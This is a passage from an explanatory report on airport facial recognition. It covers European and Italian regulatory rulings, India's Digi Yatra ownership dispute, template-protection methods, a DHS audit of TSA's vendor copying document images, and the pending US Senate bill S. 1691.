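It rejected the other two designs because operators could move passengers along in less intrusive ways, such as the first two designs or ordinary document checks. It described the benefit as "a slight increase in convenience and speed of the checks." But a thief who broke into a central store could obtain many people's templates at once, and people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

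The European Data Protection Board rejected the airport-run database even though everything in it would be deleted within 48 hours. It reasoned that an operator could later lengthen that period. This argument is not entirely convincing, since an operator could also weaken its encryption later. But if the passenger holds the only key, the operator can't read the templates already stored until the passenger next presents that key.

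The opinion covers airlines and airport operators that use face matching to speed up security, bag drop, boarding and lounge access. It excludes border control and law enforcement, and it does not decide whether passengers' consent would be valid. It also says operators should not add a face check where they do not currently have to verify identity documents, which could rule out face matching at some checkpoints however the data is stored.

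### Milan Linate

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the opinion to FaceBoarding, a working system at Milan's Linate airport. SEA, the airport operator, had launched it on May 7, 2024, about two weeks before the EDPB adopted its opinion. Passengers on ITA Airways and Scandinavian Airlines could enroll at a kiosk or in an app and then use their faces at security and boarding.

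SEA conceded to the Garante that its databases resembled the airport-run design, but argued that passengers still had a high degree of control, partly because app users kept their digital credentials on their phones. Inspectors who visited in July 2025 found that the phone held a selfie and identity details, but the template was only in SEA's central system. SEA had told app users in its privacy notice that the template stayed only on their phones.

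The inspectors also found that SEA had encrypted the identity and boarding-pass data but not the templates, according to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026). SEA replied that separate servers, firewalls and access controls gave enough protection. The Garante disagreed because the templates were so sensitive. Passengers could hardly have discovered the problem themselves. SEA Milan Airports' web page *FaceBoarding* said that SEA did not store facial images and that it encrypted identity-document data, but neither statement covers templates.

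By July 2025, 24,550 people had enrolled, or 0.75 percent of passengers on the routes involved. About nine in ten had chosen a long-term program that kept their data until the end of the year. For the others, SEA deleted the data 24 hours after takeoff.

The system also processed the faces of people who had never enrolled. Three of the 12 security gates accepted both enrolled and other passengers, and these gates photographed everyone and computed a template for each face. SEA said signs warned passengers and that it deleted these templates within 1.5 seconds. The Garante ruled that even such brief processing needed a legal basis. Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog halts facial recognition at Milan airport* (2025) attributed the suspension that September to the lack of safeguards for these passengers. The final decision was also based on central storage, weak security, long retention and the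 inaccurate notice.

SEA encrypted the templates on September 9, 2025, two days before the Garante (2025) issued its provisional order. SEA stopped the service on September 16 and had deleted all the data by October 8. Encryption alone would probably not have made the system acceptable to the Garante, because SEA would still have controlled the templates. In a later summary of the case, the Garante (2026) emphasized the central archive and passengers' lack of control over their data.

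In March 2026 the Garante declared the processing unlawful. It ordered no further corrective measures because SEA had already stopped it. The Garante withheld part of the order from publication, so it is unclear whether it also fined the company.

SEA had pointed out in its defense that the Garante inspected an earlier face-matching trial at Linate in 2023 without objecting. The Garante answered that the trial had used a different architecture from a different vendor. An airport that changes suppliers therefore can't assume an earlier inspection covers the new system.

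### Digi Yatra

India's Digi Yatra promises to store passengers' data on their phones, which Linate's app only appeared to do. Passengers use their faces at airport entrances, security checks and boarding gates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What India's DigiYatra Reveals About the Architecture of Frictionless Travel*. The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2024) told parliament that travelers' personal information is stored in a wallet on the phone, which shares an encrypted copy with the departure airport.

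In July 2024 a minister said that Digi Yatra had no central storage and that no company stored passengers' personal information. But the same answer, the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *New Version of Digi Yatra App* (2024), says the system deletes the shared data 24 hours after departure. The airport therefore keeps a copy for longer than in the EDPB's phone-based design, where the pod deletes the data as soon as the match is complete.

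Digi Yatra may be closer to a version of the airport-run database that the EDPB also described, in which passengers send their data from a phone wallet to the airport shortly before flying. The ministry didn't say in its answer who can decrypt the airport's copy or whether the comparison is one-to-one, so it is hard to tell which design Digi Yatra resembles more.

The Digi Yatra Foundation, a nonprofit company, runs the system. The Airports Authority of India owns 26 percent of the foundation and five airports own the rest, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra FRT Data* (2024). The ministry says India's right-to-information law does not apply to the foundation, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the foundation's claims.

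Data Evolve Solutions, a private company, developed the software under a 2021 agreement. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court and Digi Yatra* traces the company's break with the foundation to allegations in late 2023 that its promoter (in Indian usage, a founder or controlling shareholder) had diverted about 365 million rupees in traffic fines. In January 2024 the foundation told Data Evolve to hand over the system, the app and all operational credentials. In March the Delhi High Court, without first hearing the company's side, temporarily barred it from using or copying passenger data. Data Evolve says that the foundation withheld payments and that the software belongs to the company.

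The foundation told The Hindu in April 2024 that it no longer had any association with Data Evolve, which had handled only "the billing account and management" as a managed service provider. The foundation's chief executive said that passengers' data was only on their phones. Data Evolve may still have been able to reach more than billing records, because a managed service provider often has administrator access to the servers it looks after. The foundation evidently thought the risk serious enough to seek a court order. The order was a precaution rather than a finding, and there is no public evidence that Data Evolve misused passenger data.

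Passengers also had to install a new app that spring. The ministry said the foundation wanted to change the app's package name, the identifier app stores use, and that the stores treat an app with a new package name as a new app. It did not say why the name had to change, but the timing suggests that the dispute may have played a part. Whoever controls an app's listing can send updates to every phone that has the app, so a foundation in dispute with its developer would have good reason to create a new listing under its own control.

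The ownership of Digi Yatra is still unresolved. In October 2025 the Delhi court listed the questions for trial, including who owns the system, according to Bar and Bench's *Who owns Digi Yatra*. Whalesbook's *Telangana High Court Orders Four-Week Decision on Digi Yatra IP Dispute* describes a parallel copyright case and reports Data Evolve's allegation that the consulting firm KPMG cloned its software and installed it at 28 airports. Digi Yatra is therefore better evidence of how much a phone-based system still depends on its supplier than of whether the phone keeps data safe.

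### Protecting templates in the US systems

Touchless ID and CBP's boarding gates work more like the designs the EDPB rejected, since they search a central gallery and passengers don't hold the keys to their templates. Touchless ID is the closer comparison because it is optional and exists largely for convenience, while the border checks also serve a legal requirement to record departures. The government already has passport or visa photographs in both cases, so giving passengers the keys would not remove the original pictures, but it could reduce what a contractor maintaining the matching service can read.

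The privacy board's staff recommended a less drastic change. According to The Record's *US surveillance watchdog says expanded use of facial recognition at airports*, they asked DHS to study whether someone could reverse-engineer a template and how to reduce that risk. They also wanted DHS to explore technology that protects templates while systems create, store and search them. CBP says nobody can reconstruct a face from its templates, but the staff evidently considered the question open. Still, they described the risks of TSA's current program as "significantly mitigated."

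One kind of template protection scrambles each template with a secret. Suppose two templates are lists of numbers, *x* and *y*, and the software scores their similarity by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, written *x* · *y*. The software could first apply a secret rotation *R* to both lists, which would not change the score because (*Rx*) · (*Ry*) = *x* · *y*. A thief who stole only *Rx* could not usefully compare it with templates from ordinary photographs, and the agency could compute new templates with a different *R*.

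This simple version would not be secure enough by itself. If templates contained 512 numbers, a thief with 512 suitable pairs of original and scrambled templates could calculate *R*. A vendor that ran the matching software might already have *R*.

Homomorphic encryption offers stronger protection by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers. The server could compute the score without seeing either template, and someone else would hold the key to decrypt the result. But the calculations are much slower than ordinary matching, which is a bigger problem when searching a large gallery than when making a single comparison.

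Processing on the device reduces the number of companies that handle the data. The EDPB recommended matching on the pod or the passenger's phone and disconnecting pods from the network while they operate. It warned that matching on the phone might involve outside service providers and spread the template further. The checkpoint would also need a way to detect a tampered phone that falsely reported a match.

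### What the machine still has to read

The TSA podium already has one of the main features of the phone-based design, since passengers carry the reference photograph on their own documents. TSA's vendor was still able to extract document images. Moving templates to passengers' phones would not by itself have prevented this, because the vendor got the images from the machine that reads the documents.

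Spreading the data across many machines limits some thefts. A technician copying from one podium that screens 150 passengers an hour would need about 164 hours of operation to collect as many faces as were enrolled at Linate. But a vendor that could change the software on every podium at once could collect that many in minutes.

A digital driver's license could reduce the amount of data available to copy. The phone can send only the details the reader requests, such as a name, date of birth and portrait, and leave out the home address. The issuing state's digital signature lets the reader check that nobody has altered those details, so the reader doesn't need an image of the whole card to check for forgery. The benefit depends on how much TSA requests, and it doesn't extend to passengers who present a plastic card.

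The machine must still receive both the portrait and the live photograph in readable form. The EDPB's safeguards address part of this problem. They forbid pods to log templates and, in the design where passengers hold the keys, require maintenance to be done inside the airport without an internet connection. But Perceptics' technicians were on site when they copied border photographs to a portable drive. Closed ports, extraction logs and agency approval for copying would therefore still be necessary even if the passenger held the only permanent copy of the template.

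## What have Congress and the agencies done about the findings?

TSA could install extraction logs and close the ports on its checkpoint units without a new law, but it has not said publicly that it has done either. Congress has passed no law in response to the 2026 audit. It has mainly asked for reviews, and a bill to restrict TSA's face matching has been in a Senate committee since May 2025.

### The letters that asked for reviews

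On November 20, 2024, 12 senators from both parties asked Inspector General Joseph Cuffari to investigate TSA's program. In their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Ahead of Busy Holiday Travel Season, Merkley Urges Oversight* (2024), they noted that TSA's older units could already detect forged documents without a camera. They also cited a false-negative rate of 3 percent, which would mean more than 68,000 failed matches a day. The privacy board's staff later put the podium rate below 1 percent, so the daily number is probably less than a third of that.

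The senators also worried about where the program was heading. In April 2023 David Pekoske, then TSA's administrator, had said the agency would eventually "require biometrics across the board."

They made eight requests. They wanted covert tests with disguises and false documents, and evidence on delays, staffing, errors among demographic groups and people on the no-fly list who were caught. They also asked for reviews of opt-out notices, data deletion and data security.

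Cuffari's office announced the audit on January 21, 2025. Cuffari told the senators that their letter had helped, but that his office also weighs hotline complaints and outside reports when choosing projects. According to Biometric Update's *New TSA facial recognition audit faces skepticism*, some critics doubted that he would be tough on the department because he faced allegations of withholding important oversight reports. That worry is less convincing for this audit, since the privacy findings he published in September 2026 were quite critical of TSA.

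The audit answered only some of the senators' questions in public. It covered deletion and part of data security, and it included covert tests whose details are classified. Public accounts of the audit include no findings on delays, staffing, demographic errors or opt-out notices. Cuffari had told the senators he would also consider their request when planning future work, so later work may cover some of these topics.

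On January 14, 2025, Mark Green and Carlos Gimenez, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked GAO for a full review of TSA's biometric and AI systems. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) is more favorable to the technology than the senators' letter and mostly concerns costs, savings and speed. But one of its five questions was whether TSA's data protection policies adequately addressed the risk of breaches or misuse, which might well have led GAO to examine the vendor's access.

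Almost two years later, GAO does not appear to have published the study the committee requested. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), a separate yearly review of the department's largest purchases, reports that in October 2025 DHS dissolved a key office overseeing acquisitions and that some programs lost as much as 20 percent of their staff. Neither fact is specific to CAT-2, but an agency with fewer people managing contracts will find it harder to supervise a vendor.

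### From a ban to a set of limits

Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon first tried to stop the program. A bill he led in November 2023 would have made TSA stop using biometrics within three months of passage and get approval from Congress before starting again, GovExec (2025) reported. It never reached a vote. In May 2024 he tried to attach restrictions to a large aviation bill, but the Senate passed the bill without voting on his amendment, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley.

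On May 8, 2025, Merkley and five other senators introduced a milder bill, S. 1691, the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*. It would generally ban TSA from collecting or processing passengers' facial biometrics, with exceptions. TSA could still scan identity documents to check that they are genuine and to look up the holder's flight and screening status. It could also match faces at the checkpoint, under rules that depend on whether the passenger belongs to a "Trusted Traveler Program," the bill's term for PreCheck, Global Entry and two programs for crossing the Canadian and Mexican borders, NEXUS and SENTRI.

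| | Trusted travelers | Other passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | May opt out | Must opt in |
| Consent | No separate consent for each scan | Express consent before every scan |
| Notice | At enrollment and renewal, and at the checkpoint | At the checkpoint |
| Comparison | Passenger's document, or a gallery where the program needs one | Passenger's document only |
| Retention | Until the check ends, or 24 hours after scheduled departure for one-to-many matching | Until the check ends |
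| Retention for testing | Up to 90 days, with notice | Not allowed |

Standing in line would not count as consent, and neither would accepting general terms of service. So if a passenger put her license in the reader without saying anything, TSA would have to process her without taking a photograph. Inserting the document now turns the camera on, so TSA would have to change how the units work.

TSA would have to treat passengers in both groups equally whichever check they chose, with no extra screening or worse conditions for those who avoided the camera. It would have to tell them about the choice through clear signs and spoken announcements as they approached the podium. For trusted travelers, the notices would also have to explain how to refuse, state that refusing carries no penalty, and appear at check-in and at the gates. The bill does not extend these additional requirements to other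 passengers. This looks like an oversight, since they are the larger group and have had no notice through enrollment.

The retention limits are almost the same as TSA's current ones, but TSA could no longer lengthen them by getting a new records schedule approved. The limit on test data would be a bigger change, because TSA gives no maximum today.

Under the testing rule, TSA could keep photographs for testing only from trusted travelers, in an area separate from ordinary screening. These travelers are unlikely to be representative of all passengers, so the results would be a less reliable guide to how often the software fails for everyone else.

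The bill would also ban passive surveillance. TSA could not use face matching to track or identify passengers outside the screening location, to target people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or for wide-scale monitoring. Much of this resembles DHS Directive 026-11, the policy that disappeared from the department's website in 2025. The ban would apply only to TSA, so CBP could continue to photograph people at boarding gates.

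Finally, GAO would have to study the program every year and report on whether face matching improves security, how often it makes mistakes, how it affects costs and passengers, and how to protect privacy. The reports would be unclassified, though GAO could add a classified annex. They might eventually give the public a measure of effectiveness, which the inspector general's covert tests did not.

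The bill has two drafting problems. It would bar TSA from sharing biometric information outside the agency except for testing, but Touchless ID works by sending the passenger's photograph to CBP's matching service. Read literally, the bill would forbid this matching while also setting a deletion deadline for it. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but a committee could more easily fix the problem by adding one phrase. The bill also labels a new subsection (m) but refers to it as (n) when amending the laws on which TSA bases its authority.

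### Would it have covered the vendor's copies?

The bill would probably not have covered the copying that the inspector general reported. Its limits on sharing and retention apply to biometric information collected through face matching. It defines biometric information as data, such as face templates, generated by measuring or processing physical characteristics. The vendor was able to extract images of licenses and passports, which come from the document reader. The bill expressly lets TSA scan those documents and sets no deadline for deleting the images.

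A passenger could argue that the bill covers the portrait on a license because the unit uses it for matching. That argument is stronger under the general ban, which covers data collected "through or for" face recognition, than under the sharing and retention limits, which cover only data collected through it. Even if the argument succeeded, the sharing prohibition applies to TSA, which did not know that the vendor was extracting the data. The bill does not say whether a contractor repairing a TSA machine is outside the agency.

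None of its clauses would have required:

- a log of what the vendor extracted
- proof that the vendor had deleted its copies
- notice to passengers whose documents the vendor had copied

The bill would require TSA to make a one-time disposal, within 90 days of enactment, of any biometric information that the new rules would not have let it collect or keep. But the bill does not require evidence of disposal, and TSA could not search for copies it did not know about. GAO could examine vendor access in its yearly studies, since it would have to recommend privacy protections, but the bill would not require it to do so. The bill also contains no penalties and gives passengers no right to sue.

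This is partly because the sponsors wrote the bill 16 months before the audit became public. They were mainly concerned with the camera and what the government might do with the pictures. To cover the vendor's copies, they would have to extend the limits to everything the unit reads, apply them to contractors, and require TSA to record each extraction.

### The arguments over the bill

Merkley argues that nobody should have to accept a face scan to travel, and that no government should have a national surveillance system. His argument does not depend on TSA misusing the cameras now. TSA can end the opt-out by changing its own policy, and Pekoske's remark shows that its leadership had considered doing so. Pekoske has since left the agency, which still describes the photograph as voluntary, so his remark may not reflect its current plans.

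*Merkley Statement on His Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, also cites the Algorithmic Justice League's survey, including its finding that 67 percent of those who opted out had problems. The survey relied on volunteers, so the percentage is a poor estimate for passengers in general.

The bill's supporters include the American Civil Liberties Union, EPIC, Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight and Fight for the Future, according to Senator Jeff Merkley's office. The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents TSA officers, also endorsed it. Its members have an interest in having people continue to check identities, but they would also have to ask each passenger for consent.

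TSA does not appear to have published a position on the bill. It generally defends the matching as accurate, fast and optional. Airlines and biometrics companies have argued against the bill itself, saying it would hold back modernization of a check TSA must do anyway.

This objection is weaker for PreCheck lanes, where the bill would keep the opt-out system the industry prefers, than for ordinary lanes, particularly those with e-gates. An airport that used these automatic barriers would have to run a staffed lane beside them that was just as easy to choose, which would reduce the savings.

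The bill also has a security drawback that its supporters seldom discuss. In ordinary lanes, it would bar TSA from comparing passengers with government photographs, a check that could expose forged licenses carrying the impostor's own picture. Losing that check may be acceptable in exchange for keeping ordinary passengers out of galleries, but nobody can say how much security would be lost while TSA has no count of the impostors it misses.

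A House bill, H.R. 3782, would go further and prohibit the whole federal government from using face recognition to verify identity, according to a May 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service. The privacy board's staff wanted any further expansion by TSA to wait for "full public disclosure and debate" and a finding that the benefits outweighed the risks, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*, but they did not ask TSA to stop using the technology. The board has had little power to push for these conditions since January 2025, when President Trump fired its three Democratic members.

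The Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider S. 1691 on July 30, 2025, but took it off the agenda. Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025) reported that airline and travel groups had objected. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, who had signed the 2024 letter asking for an audit, said some members had questions and that work would continue.

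The bill was still before the committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How audit recommendations are closed

Without a new law, the pressure on TSA comes mainly from the audit process. After the inspector general issues a report, the department has 90 days to state whether it agrees with each recommendation and what it will do, a response called a "management decision." If the auditors accept the plan, they mark the recommendation resolved but leave it open until the agency sends satisfactory evidence that it has done the work.

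When an agency disagrees with a recommendation, it can negotiate with the auditors, who may accept a different fix for the same problem. Federal rules require each agency to have a senior official responsible for settling such disputes, but that official works for the agency, and the inspector general cannot overrule a refusal. The inspector general can keep the recommendation open and list it in a twice-yearly report to Congress, which can hold hearings or attach conditions to the agency's budget.

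Agencies eventually carry out most recommendations, at least those from GAO. ExecutiveGov reported that DHS had implemented 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. DHS still had 507 open GAO recommendations in July 2026. The percentage counts a minor paperwork fix the same as a major security repair, and it depends on what auditors accept as proof. For example, GAO closed its recommendation that CBP audit partners and contractors, but GAO's explanation for closing it doesn't mention an audit of any contractor.

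The process can also fail before it begins, as it did with the separate, classified audit of TSA's weapons screening. CBS News reported that on September 18, 2025, DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders. The inspector general issued the final report on November 1, so a management decision was due around January 30, 2026. The inspector general's office asked DHS for a response in December, February and March, and was still waiting in late March.

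The auditors classed those recommendations as "open and unresolved," the same status as three of the nine recommendations in the audit of TSA's face matching. The label can mean that the agency has refused, has agreed but offered an inadequate plan, or has not answered. In the weapons case, the people who would have had to fix the checkpoints could not read the finding.

The face-matching audit is further along, because TSA did respond to all nine recommendations. If the 90 days started when the inspector general published the summary, they will end on December 14, 2026. The full report may have reached TSA earlier, in which case the deadline has already passed.

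### Since September 2026

As of early December 2026, no readily available TSA statement describes new limits on the CAT-2 vendor, a search for old copies or any notice to affected passengers. TSA has described changes to its employees' network accounts, but those respond to a different audit. The agency accepted all three privacy recommendations, so it may have started work on the vendor problem without announcing it.

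No reaction to the vendor finding is readily available from any member of Congress, including the senators who had asked for the audit. They may have responded in private letters or briefings. The summary came out seven weeks before the midterm elections, when members were busy campaigning. The clearest public response came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where Cope and Ladun wrote in October that the audit had "massive privacy implications" for travelers.

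Touchless ID grew from 10 airports in spring 2025 to 65, mostly while S. 1691 was in committee. When the bill was new, Biometric Update expected TSA to take until 2049 to bring face matching to all of its more than 400 airports. TSA's fact sheet now lists about 350 airports, so the agency seems well ahead of that schedule, even if some of those airports lack face matching.

CBP is also expanding. Kimery reported on its search for walk-through cameras on September 15, 2026, the day the inspector general published the summary. TSA has not announced a pause in installing CAT-2 units while it works out how to track what its vendor copies from them.
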